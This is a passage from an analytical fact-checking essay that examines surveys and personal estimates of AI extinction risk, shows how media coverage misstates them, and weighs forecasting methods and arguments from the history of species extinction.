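| CFR | 350 foreign policy experts | Published 2026 | AI and its governance in 2035 | 5% expected domestic institutions to keep pace |
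| Field's interviews | 25 AI researchers | Published 2026 | AI that builds its own successor | Worry about automating AI research itself |
| Survey reported by Sandle | AI researchers | Reported 7 November 2026 | Whether to slow or stop frontier development | More than half in favour |

The AAAI result is useful to sceptics because it is relevant to their premise that AI progress has limits. But the question was about scaling up *current* approaches, which mostly means giving today's kinds of model more data and computing power. A respondent could expect that to fail and still expect somebody to find a better method next year. The result also reflects what researchers believed before the advances of 2026. In the same survey, 77% prioritised designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly, but people can hold that research preference for reasons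 unrelated to extinction.

CFR's 350 experts specialize in foreign policy, so they are a sensible group to ask about treaties. More than 80% of them expected AI governance to be fragmented, and more than 70% thought that a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change. They were judging what would move governments, not how probable an accident is, and they aren't AI researchers, so the survey doesn't show that "most experts expect an AI catastrophe." They were also almost evenly split on how many actors would be able to build frontier AI (the most capable systems) in 2035: 46% expected only a few, and 54% expected dozens of states and other groups.

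The summit's 25% is the highest median in the table, and its respondents were the most strongly selected. People go to such an event because they already think existential risk deserves their time, and the 59 are those who agreed to share their answers publicly. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their agreement with a particular set of ideas. The respondents may know more about the risk than anyone else, but their average can't represent the field's.

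The question also asked for the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 from any cause, without mentioning AI. One respondent wrote that most of their probability came from things like nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was a much greater danger. So reporting this survey as "AI safety leaders see a 25% chance that AI will kill everyone" would get both the cause and the outcome wrong.

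Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, loosely characterises the forecasters in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* as junior AI professionals whose outlook is common in the AI safety community. Their answers show the effect of selection more clearly, because they were asked a question close to AI Impacts' broad one. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes like human extinction. Among AI Impacts' respondents in 2023, 38% gave 10% or more.

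The Institute for Security and Technology, another American think tank, surveyed national security professionals with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The full report is *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, 2026). *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the institute's announcement, reports that 61% of respondents thought the chance of an AI-induced catastrophe had reached their own threshold for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. This figure could easily be mistaken for the probability of a catastrophe. One person's threshold might be 1% and another's 30%, and the figure doesn't show what the thresholds were.

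Sandle's report is the newest and needs the most checking before use. Sandle reports that more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The significance of that result depends on how many people the pollsters questioned, how they found them, and how many chose "slow" rather than "stop". Researchers could also want a slower pace while thinking extinction very unlikely. Until somebody traces the figure to the pollsters' own report, it is second-hand and only weak support for an argument.

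*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from July, has 1,171 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies. It can't show what share of employees agree with it, because a petition counts only the people who do. The text is also milder than a call to slow down. The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, and a person could sign it hoping that nobody ever has to use those tools. The concern does reach senior staff, since the signatories include the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic.

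### An old survey with a new date

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013: attendees of conferences on the theory of AI, attendees of conferences on AGI, members of a Greek AI association, and highly cited AI researchers. The 170 respondents gave a median estimate of an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050, and they put the chance that it would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three. The paper was published in a book in 2016.

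The paper appeared in August 2025 on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, and summaries then presented the survey as new. The abstract gives the survey's dates, so a quick check would have prevented the mistake.

Müller and Bostrom's results don't look old. AI Impacts' respondents in 2023 gave an even chance of machines doing every task better than people by 2047, which falls within the range Müller and Bostrom had reported a decade earlier. A wrong date does harm when somebody uses the survey to show a trend. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave an average of 18% to an "extremely bad" outcome, and the average on AI Impacts' broad question in 2023 was 9%. If the 18% were dated 2025, experts would appear to have become twice as worried in two years, when the later survey actually had the lower figure. Even the drop isn't good evidence that experts became less worried, because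 people who attend a conference on AGI aren't typical of AI researchers.

So the claim that "a survey found that experts see a one in three chance of a bad outcome" is *accurate but out of date*. It would be *false* to say that a 2025 survey found this.

### A vote share that became a probability

In the other case, the error started with the people who ran the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to collect monthly forecasts from computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists. The panel includes over 300 of these experts and 60 superforecasters, who were selected for their unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. It is broader than most panels, and its forecasts are specific enough to check against what happens.

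One question described three scenarios for the state of AI at the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The institute wrote in its first results, published in November 2025, that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of this scenario.

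The institute asked the experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. Forecasters sometimes use questions like this when no official statistic will settle the matter, because the vote can at least be counted. The experts were therefore forecasting shares of a vote, not the probability that each scenario would happen.

Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of her colleagues to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, she expects 10% of them to choose it anyway, since people disagree about such things. Her average forecast of the vote is then:

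0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 10% = 26%

But she thinks the single most likely result is a vote of 10%. She could reasonably answer 26% or 10%, and neither is her own 20%. If she guessed differently about her colleagues, the same belief would lead to other answers, so we can't work out from the 23% what the experts believed.

A reader of the institute's forum post, *Introducing LEAP*, first raised a simpler problem. The question asked which of three scenarios would fit *best*, so a panellist could choose the rapid one even if several of its details never came true. The institute agreed to correct that. The reader then noticed that the answers might not be probabilities. A blogger who goes by titotal raised this with the institute, explained the problem in full in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and recommended asking for the probability directly.

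After readers checked the claim against the survey question, the institute corrected the report and the post. Both now say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

The old version is still in circulation. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* presented the figure as the odds that experts gave to the tech leaders' timeline, and AIgazine wrote of "23% odds on rapid AI progress". On the corrected page, an automatic summary in the comments still attributes the 23% chance to the experts. The claim that experts give rapid progress a 23% chance is *unsupported*. The true average could be higher or lower, so the number is not evidence for sceptics who quote it to show that experts doubt the AI companies.

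LEAP does contain direct forecasts that are more useful, but they go out of date quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster gave an even chance of this by 2028. The research organisation METR, whose tests will settle the question, added a new Anthropic model to its results on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

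### What the surveys support together

Most of these surveys did not include a question about how likely extinction is. The closest estimates are medians of 5% among researchers who wrote machine-learning papers and 25% among people at the summit, but both questions combined extinction with disempowerment. Averaging the two would be meaningless. The gap mostly reflects who was surveyed, so a claim about what "AI experts believe" is incomplete unless it specifies which experts.

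The results consistently show that concern about severe harm is widespread among researchers but is not their main preoccupation. In Bao and colleagues' survey, the largest group of scientists (41%) saw both high risks and high benefits, and only 9.5% were in the group the researchers called sceptical. In the UCL survey, 87% thought that the benefits of AI at least balance the risks. Someone who expects AI to do great good can still give catastrophe a 5% or 10% chance. These results count against the idea that the profession is in despair. They count equally against the sceptical premise that most experts worry about other things, if that premise means that experts have considered extinction and dismissed it.

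Support for caution is also broad and doesn't depend on fear of extinction. Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten of UCL's respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed. Pew's experts, like the public, wanted more regulation. Campaigners can fairly cite these results as support for developing AI more carefully, but not as a count of researchers who fear that everyone will die.

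## What does a personal estimate of the chance of doom tell us?

Readers can at least inspect a survey's sample, but much of the public argument about AI relies on single numbers from well-known people. Axios described a panic in September 2026 as millions of people discovered that leading researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or "sometimes far higher". These numbers are not directly comparable because the speakers attach them to different events, deadlines and conditions.

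| Speaker | Figure | Event | Deadline | Condition or caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | Within three decades | Calls such numbers a "wild guess" |
| Dario Amodei | 25%, earlier 10–25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None quoted | Earlier range included misuse and conflict |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | AI ends humanity | None quoted | None quoted |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% or 99.99% | AI ends humanity | None quoted | Outlets disagree on the figure |
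| Yann LeCun | No number | "Doom" | None quoted | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" |
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | September 2036 | Personal view |
| Neel Nanda | At least 10% | Human extinction | None quoted | Calls the figure "ridiculously high" |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | None | Claims no precision |
| Alex Turner, September 2026 | About one in three | AI takeover | None quoted | None quoted |
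| Alex Turner, October 2026 | One in three | AI kills humanity | Ten years | "It depends on what we do next" |

Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has given two figures. Fortune (2026) gives 10% to 20%, while *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes him in 2024 putting the risk at "more than 50 percent". Hinton has explained that the higher figure is his own impression and the lower one allows for colleagues who see less danger. According to Axios, he also told CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". Musk said in March 2024 that he probably agreed with Hinton on 10% or 20%, so their figures are not two independent opinions.

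Windows Central gives Yampolskiy's estimate as 99.9%, and Axios gives it as 99.99%. Humanity's chance of survival is ten times lower under the second figure, 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, but nobody has evidence that could distinguish between the two.

According to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026), Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, gave the same one-in-three chance to an AI takeover with no deadline and to the death of humanity within ten years. The first event is much broader, so the same number fits both only if he thinks nearly every takeover would kill everyone by 2036. A simpler reading is that "one in three" expresses how worried he is, whichever outcome he is discussing. He has called the estimate an intuitive judgment.

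Irving, who was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, explains in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that his 50% estimate reflects several unresolved fundamental debates about AI. A person who doesn't know which of two things will happen can easily arrive at 50%, but the same person would arrive at a third if someone listed three outcomes. Irving gives reasons for his estimate, from what AI could do to how people might respond, so it isn't only a reflection of ignorance. It could also easily be misquoted as a prediction that everyone dies within ten years, when he writes that our actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome.

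### What happens in the retelling

The claim that Amodei gives extinction a 10% to 25% chance is *misleading as worded*. On a podcast in 2023, he gave a 10% to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, including through misuse and conflict. He later gave a 25% chance of the future going "really, really badly". Fortune quoted those words but paraphrased the future as "our existence", and CryptoSlate's *'People deserve to know this threat is coming'* turned the range into a "10-25% chance of extinction". Even Shendruk, who wants people to stop trusting these numbers, defined p(doom) as the probability of extinction and listed Amodei at 10–25%.

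Hubinger's post was short and clear, but reporters still changed most of it. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) dropped "more than" and added the condition "without proper safeguards", which was not in the post. Read literally, the CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) gives the probability that such an outcome is possible. Hubinger had written that AI could kill all humans and had separately stated how likely he thought that was.

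Some coverage has moved the deadline earlier, and some has moved it later. The headline *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's date, though the article's summary keeps them apart. Shendruk also combined the two. *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (Leong, 2026) attributes Hubinger's ten years to Coxon. The date can matter as much as the percentage, because someone who expects most of the danger after 2030 could give extinction a 12% chance by 2036 but only 2% by 2030.

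Paul Christiano's estimates show how one speaker can be the source of several headline figures. After a 2023 podcast, *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (Bove, 2023) reported that he gave those odds to a takeover that leaves many or most people dead. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* reported a 50% chance of doom from the same interview. The estimates are compatible because doom was the broader event. In his more careful breakdown, quoted in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, he gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future in that time.

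Christiano, who now sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, gave two more figures in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026. He put "maybe 20 percent" on AI disrupting normal life within a year, because people are dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage. He also said that building AI as fast as possible would mean "something like a coin flip" of a takeover. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, quotes both statements accurately, but opens by suggesting that a coin toss may be our best odds over the next year or so. This combines the probability from the second statement with the deadline from the first, and omits the condition that AI is built as fast as possible.

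The headline of Gibbs (2026), *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, is based on the same lecture. Christiano said this of "most people in this room". The claim is weaker than it sounds, because people die of many things and the most likely cause can have a probability well below 50%.

Yudkowsky and Soares collect such figures on their companion page but object to giving a single p(doom). One person may give a high number because they think society can't prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think it can but won't. The two would recommend very different things.

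### Who ends up on the list

These people are not a random sample. Everyone quoted on that companion page had already endorsed a warning by signing the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Nanda's figure comes from video testimonials that Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, collected from current and former employees of AI companies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

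An average of published p(doom) figures usually leaves out people who give no number, such as Jason Wolfe of OpenAI. They include many sceptics who think the question has no numerical answer. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind told Fortune that the risk is "not zero" and that anything more would be a guess. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) calls it irresponsible to predict that AI will soon kill everyone, and he offers no percentage of his own.

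A personal estimate of the chance of doom can also leave out people who are worried about something else. Vie McCoy resigned from OpenAI in December 2026 over the prospect that humanity could survive, and perhaps prosper, under the permanent rule of machines. *OpenAI Researcher Resigns, Warns Humanity Could Be Ruled by Machines* (The Intellectualist, 2026) quotes McCoy's term for this, "p(zoo) rather than p(doom)".

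### No base rate, no tested model, no track record

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against using these numbers. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

One way to estimate a probability is from how often similar events have happened. An insurer can use the rate at which drivers in a city crash, but there is no such base rate for AI, which has never caused human extinction or anything close to it. As a substitute, Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, collected benchmarks from several kinds of event for the chance of extinction, or of AI capturing humanity's resources. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that past accidents and industrial revolutions are no evidence of whether anyone will build superintelligence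 or lose control of it. Counting the deaths that AI has caused so far wouldn't help either. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, thinks such a count would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but only from today's AI, not from the future systems that people fear.

The second way is deduction from a theory. Physicists can estimate the risk from asteroids because they know how often small ones hit the Earth and how the energy of an impact relates to its damage. AI risk depends on technology and politics, and nobody has equations of that kind for those. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates built a model and got a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. But his inputs were uncertain by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so the result is still a guess even if the arithmetic is correct.

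That leaves subjective judgment, which people might trust if the forecaster had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a record doesn't help with very small risks. Forecaster F always reports the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does too, but never goes below 1%, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance. F is better, but the two differ on only a few questions and by tiny amounts. With the logarithmic scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that F would outscore G. With the Brier score, another standard measure, it would take about a trillion.

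They also argue that scoring encourages exaggeration. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so it is safer to report the high end of one's range. This step is weaker. As their own footnote says, the rule rewards reporting the *mean* of one's range, which is a reasonable thing to report. Suppose someone is 90% confident that the true risk is 0.1% and 10% confident that it is 20%. Then:

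0.90 × 0.1% + 0.10 × 20% = 2.09%

Given what that person believes, the overall chance of catastrophe is 2.09%. This is far above the 0.1% that the person thinks most likely, but it is not exaggerated.

### The tournament of 2022

The most thorough attempt to produce better estimates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its 169 participants included AI experts, specialists in other risks and superforecasters. For months they made forecasts, explained their reasoning and tried to change one another's minds, and they could win money for persuading others. Nobody could collect a prize after human extinction, and forecasts for 2100 would take decades to check, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts. This encourages careful answers if effort brings everyone closer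 to the truth, but it may reward guessing what others will guess if there is little evidence to find.

The median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. The middle half of the experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' answers ran from almost zero to about 1%. Shendruk adds that the highest median, 4.75%, came from specialists in existential risk in general.

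Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that there was too little evidence to persuade anyone. The result is consistent with that explanation, but it could also mean that each participant trusted their own reading of the same evidence.

The institute also found that members of the public gave answers almost six orders of magnitude lower when it asked them for odds as "1 in X" instead of a percentage. A full six orders would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million. People may treat 1% as the smallest answer on a percentage scale, though it means 1 in 100. A percentage from an ordinary poll about extinction may therefore depend more on the answer format than on what respondents believe. These respondents weren't experts, so an expert's 3% might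 not shrink as much.

In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-run forecasts against events. Experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. For example, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%.

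In their essay, written before this check, Narayanan and Kapoor said that if we trust any of the extinction estimates, it should be the superforecasters', because superforecasters tend to outperform experts in a field. But the experts' predictions of AI progress turned out to be more accurate. This doesn't make the experts' 3% correct, because predicting how fast AI improves is different from predicting whether it kills everyone. The institute found no clear link between participants' short-run accuracy and their long-run estimates of risk. Still, we now have much less reason to give the superforecasters' lower figure special weight.

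### The forecasts of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its LEAP panel of experts and superforecasters on the subject again between 19 May and 10 June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the chances they gave to a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. They answered separately for a world where AI in 2030 is still a capable assistant and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

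| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute summarises the difference as roughly fivefold, which fits the two later dates, but for 2030 the difference is more than twelvefold. Quoting the 10% as the experts' chance of extinction would be *misleading as worded*, because the figure applies only if progress is rapid, and a catastrophe of that size could leave nine-tenths of humanity alive.

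The panel also considered a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave this 70%, the median expert 62% and the public 35%. The superforecasters gave the highest estimate here, although they had given the lowest for extinction in 2022. These forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened, unlike forecasts of extinction.

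### Does policy need a number anyway?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting AI development because of these forecasts, not to people making them. They argue that a democratic government should not restrict its citizens because of a disputed belief that a reasonable person could refuse to accept, so those who want restrictions must justify their probabilities. Fact-checking cannot settle whether this political principle is right.

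Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that assigning probabilities to such events can help policy. Hickman worked at Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts. One of her arguments is that stated probabilities make people accountable, because others can track who is usually right. This works for forecasts about AI milestones, which Narayanan and Kapoor also support, but not for extinction, because no one would be left to check the forecasts.

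The more general reply is that policy depends on guesses whether or not anybody states them. A government that leaves AI development alone is relying on the risk being low enough, or on restrictions doing too little good. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restricting AI development was likely to *increase* existential risk, and a reader commenting under their essay asked how they could know that if such forecasts are so unreliable. The objection is fair, because comparing the risk with and without restrictions takes the same kind of judgment that they reject. They left the argument for their claim to a later essay.

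Even if we need a guess, any particular guess may be a bad one. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) is unsure how worried to be, but reasons that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The multiplication is right if he means 0.1 percentage points. But the calculation depends on how much the mathematicians' work would reduce the risk, which is even harder to estimate than the risk itself.

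A decision often doesn't require a precise estimate. In a population of about eight billion, the superforecasters' 0.38% would mean about 30 million expected deaths, so a government that accepted it would have reason to spend heavily on prevention. A risk of 1 in 20 million would mean about 400. Asking whether the risk is near 1% is more useful than arguing over whether it is 10% or 20%, though the available methods can't settle either question.

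Sceptics are right that these probabilities have no scientific basis, if they mean that the estimates lack a base rate, a tested model and a relevant track record. The same objection applies equally to a confident claim that the risk is negligible. A personal estimate is still testimony that someone who knows the field takes the danger seriously.

### Would you board the aircraft?

People often illustrate a 10% chance of doom by asking who would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing. *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy* (Winnerman, 2026) compares it to a car that nobody would allow on the road at those odds, and CryptoSlate compares it to a dangerous drug.

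The comparison correctly shows how large a 10% risk is. Commercial flights have a fatal accident roughly once in several million departures. If 10% of flights crashed, an airport with 1,000 departures a day would have 100 crashes each day.

Shendruk objects that the odds of dying in a plane crash come from more than a century of aviation data, while the odds of AI causing extinction have no comparable basis. She is right about the evidence, but a passenger doesn't need that much data to decide against boarding. If several of the engineers who built a plane said they personally feared a crash, most people would wait for an inspection, even if the engineers had guessed their percentages. Regulators also expect the manufacturer of a new aircraft to show that it is safe before it carries passengers. People who compare AI to a plane usually want the same rule for AI. They may be right, but the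 comparison assumes that rule and gives no argument for it.

Deciding whether to develop AI also differs from deciding whether to board an aircraft. A passenger who stays at home loses a trip, but stopping or slowing AI could mean going without new medicines or letting a less careful developer get ahead, so a fair version of the comparison would have to make staying at home dangerous too. On the other hand, a person can refuse to board an aircraft, but nobody can opt out of a world with superintelligence in it, and a plane crash doesn't kill everyone who stayed at home.

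## Does the history of species extinction support the argument?

AI has never wiped out a species, so people who warn that it could cause human extinction often look for precedents in biology. Two common claims are that more than 99% of all species that ever lived are extinct, and that more intelligent species wipe out less intelligent ones, as humans did.

### Where the 99% comes from

*AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a review of research on language models, gives the first claim in its section on existential risks and adds that the species died out "due to various risks". The section then discusses how AI might threaten humanity. Researchers often cite the palaeontologist David Raup for the figure, in particular his book *Extinction: Bad Genes or Bad Luck?* Some estimates are higher. *Mass-extinction*, a 1994 paper, says that only about one species in a thousand is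 still alive, which would put the extinct share at about 99.9%.

Nobody has counted these species, so the percentage comes from estimating how often new species have replaced old ones. The ecologist May (2012), in *Q&A*, thought that biologists had documented only between a fifth and a half of the species alive today, and most extinct species left no fossil that anyone has found. To make the estimate, palaeontologists work out how long a typical species lasts in groups that fossilise well. May reproduces a table by Raup that gives about 1 million years for mammals, 4 to 5 million for marine animals and 11 million for invertebrates.

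A simplified calculation assumes that the number of species stays constant and that each lasts five million years. Over 600 million years, roughly the history of animal life, the Earth would have replaced its full set of species 120 times. Today's set would be one of 121, so 99.2% of all species would be extinct. An average lifespan of one million years gives 99.8%, and ten million gives 98.4%. The number of species has grown over that time, which lowers these percentages somewhat, but nearly all species are still extinct on any reasonable assumptions, so the claim is *accurate*.

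Some of those species didn't die out in the usual sense. May points out that one species can gradually turn into another with a different name, as the early horse *Eohippus* evolved into today's horse. The fossil record then shows an extinction even though the animals left descendants.

### The natural risk in one century

It took hundreds of millions of years for the extinct share to reach 99%. Most people who were ever born are dead too, but a healthy thirty-year-old can't work out from that how likely she is to die this year. She would need a death rate. For species, we can get one from the average lifespan, which May puts at around 1 to 10 million years for animals:

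100 years ÷ 1,000,000 years = 1 in 10,000 per century

100 years ÷ 10,000,000 years = 1 in 100,000 per century

Mammals are at the riskier end of this range. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* uses a slightly higher natural rate for vertebrates, two extinctions per 10,000 species per century, or 1 in 5,000. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is about 10,000 times the rate for a typical mammal. The history of species extinction provides almost no evidence for a risk that high, so the case for it has to rest on evidence about AI.

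Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used our own species' record instead of other animals' lifespans. Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, and they would be unlikely to have lasted so long if the natural risk were high. If the risk per year is a constant *μ*, the chance of surviving for *t* years is:

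chance of survival = e^(−*μt*)

With an annual risk of about 1 in 14,000, *μt* is about 14, and the chance of surviving 200,000 years is roughly one in a million. The researchers therefore treat 1 in 14,000 as an almost certain upper limit. They also calculated a less cautious limit, at which the chance of survival would have been 10%, and repeated both calculations for the whole genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old. The last column converts their annual limits to limits per century.

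| Track record | Chance of surviving that long at the limit | Upper limit per year | Upper limit per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in a million | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 140 |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 870 |
| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in a million | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 8,700 |

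The actual risk could be far below all of these figures, so it would be a mistake to quote 1 in 140 as the natural chance of human extinction this century.

The method assumes that natural risks have stayed the same or fallen. That is plausible because humans now live in large numbers almost everywhere and eat nearly anything, which makes a species harder to kill off. *Extinction of the human species* similarly argues that a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it eliminated virtually everyone across very different environments and our ability to learn and respond fell short.

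Survivorship bias is a subtler problem. Only a species that lasts long enough to develop science can examine its own record, so our long record might just reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with four models of how a species reaches that stage. If it gets there by a single chance step, the bias changes the limits on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two. This is because, in a very dangerous world, most surviving species would have developed science early and would look back on a short history.

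The bias becomes severe only if early science is next to impossible, for instance because it takes a fixed 200,000 years. The researchers find this implausible. They note that with an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, surviving that long would be a 1 in 200 million event, and they see no reason to think an unusually early start to science is even less likely than that. (Their own formula gives about 1 in 485 million, which makes their point slightly stronger.)

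These limits apply only to natural risks, so a sceptic can't use 200,000 years of human survival as evidence that AI is safe. The researchers write that no similar guarantee exists for dangers our ancestors did not face, such as nuclear weapons, biotechnology and artificial general intelligence. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. On those odds, if only one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone, the risk of extinction that year was still more than four times the most cautious limit.

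### "Because we were smarter"

The second claim is more relevant to AI because it concerns what happens when a more capable kind of being appears. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* calls this the "second species argument", which starts from the premise that humans dominate other animals and have driven some of them extinct.

Max Tegmark has made the argument many times. In 2023 he told Swedish television, as translated in Jamaica Gleaner's *Expert says that AI could wipe out the human race* (2023), that humans had already exterminated "about half of the other species on earth". He explained, "Because we were smarter, they had no control." In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), he said that we were also smarter than the Neanderthals and "that's why things didn't go so well for them".

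The best records of extinct species are in the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which assesses species one by one. The World Economic Forum's *Over a quarter of species measured are at risk of extinction* (2019) reported that the list then covered 105,732 species and recorded 873 extinctions since 1500, or 0.8%. Fräßdorf reported in *2026: IUCN lists 15 more animal species as extinct* (2026) that the list covered 175,909 species in July 2026, and that 49,505 of them, or 28%, faced an elevated risk of extinction. Even if all of these died out, well under half of the species on the list would be extinct.

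The number of recorded extinctions is a minimum. Most of the 15 animals that IUCN added in July had disappeared decades earlier. Scientists first described three of them, small Australian marsupials called mulgaras, in 2023, although nobody has recorded one since 1965. The Red List also covers only extinctions since 1500, by which time humans had been hunting large animals for tens of thousands of years.

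Mammals are a good test because biologists know them well and can trace their losses much further back. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* counts about 5,700 living species and at least 351 that have died out in the past 126,000 years, or about 6% of the total. For half of all species to have died out, other groups would need to have lost a far larger share than mammals, but the evidence suggests they have lost a smaller one. Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, found that 102 genera (groups of closely related species) had died out in the past 500 years, most of them mammals or birds. Ray-finned fishes had lost only four genera, or 0.08%. Tegmark's statement that humans have exterminated half of all other species is *false*.

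The 351 mammals include mammoths, giant ground sloths and other large Ice Age animals. Their number alone doesn't show that humans killed them. If a mammal species lasts a million years on average, about 700 of 5,700 species would die out naturally in 126,000 years. That is more than the record shows, though the record surely misses many small animals. The evidence that early hunters were responsible is which animals died out and when. Large, slow-breeding mammals that had survived earlier swings in climate disappeared on several continents, often after people arrived. Researchers still disagree about how much the changing climate contributed.

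Human responsibility is much clearer for recent extinctions. At the same natural rate, mammals would have lost about three species since 1500, but they lost 80.

Claims about how much humans have sped up extinction also need checking. May estimates that species are disappearing at 1,000 to 10,000 times the natural rate, based on the loss of about one bird or mammal species a year from a group of 1,400. But he says in the same article that there are over 10,000 species of birds and about 5,000 of mammals, which would make the increase roughly 65 to 650 times. That is still enormous, and it fits *Vertebrates on the brink*, which reports that 543 vertebrate species have disappeared since 1900. At the natural rate, about six of the 29,400 species in that study would disappear per century.

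### Fewer animals or fewer species?

Tegmark also wrote in TIME of the "83% of wild mammals we've so far killed off". That figure is the fall in the combined weight of wild mammals since the beginning of civilisation. A species can lose nine-tenths of its members and still exist, so mammals could lose 83% of their combined weight but only about 6% of their species.

The Living Planet Index, published by WWF and the Zoological Society of London, tracks wildlife by averaging the relative changes in separate vertebrate populations. Its 2024 edition gave an average decline of 73% in monitored populations between 1970 and 2020. A small population can affect this average as much as a large one, so the figure doesn't mean that 73% of animals have gone, let alone 73% of species, though people often misread it that way.

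Suppose there are 10,000 antelope in one place and 100 frogs in another. The antelope stay at 10,000, and the frogs fall to 10. The index uses a geometric mean, which for two populations is the square root of the two ratios multiplied together:

√(1 × 0.1) = 0.32

The average decline is therefore 68%. But the total number of animals has fallen by less than 1%, and neither species is extinct.

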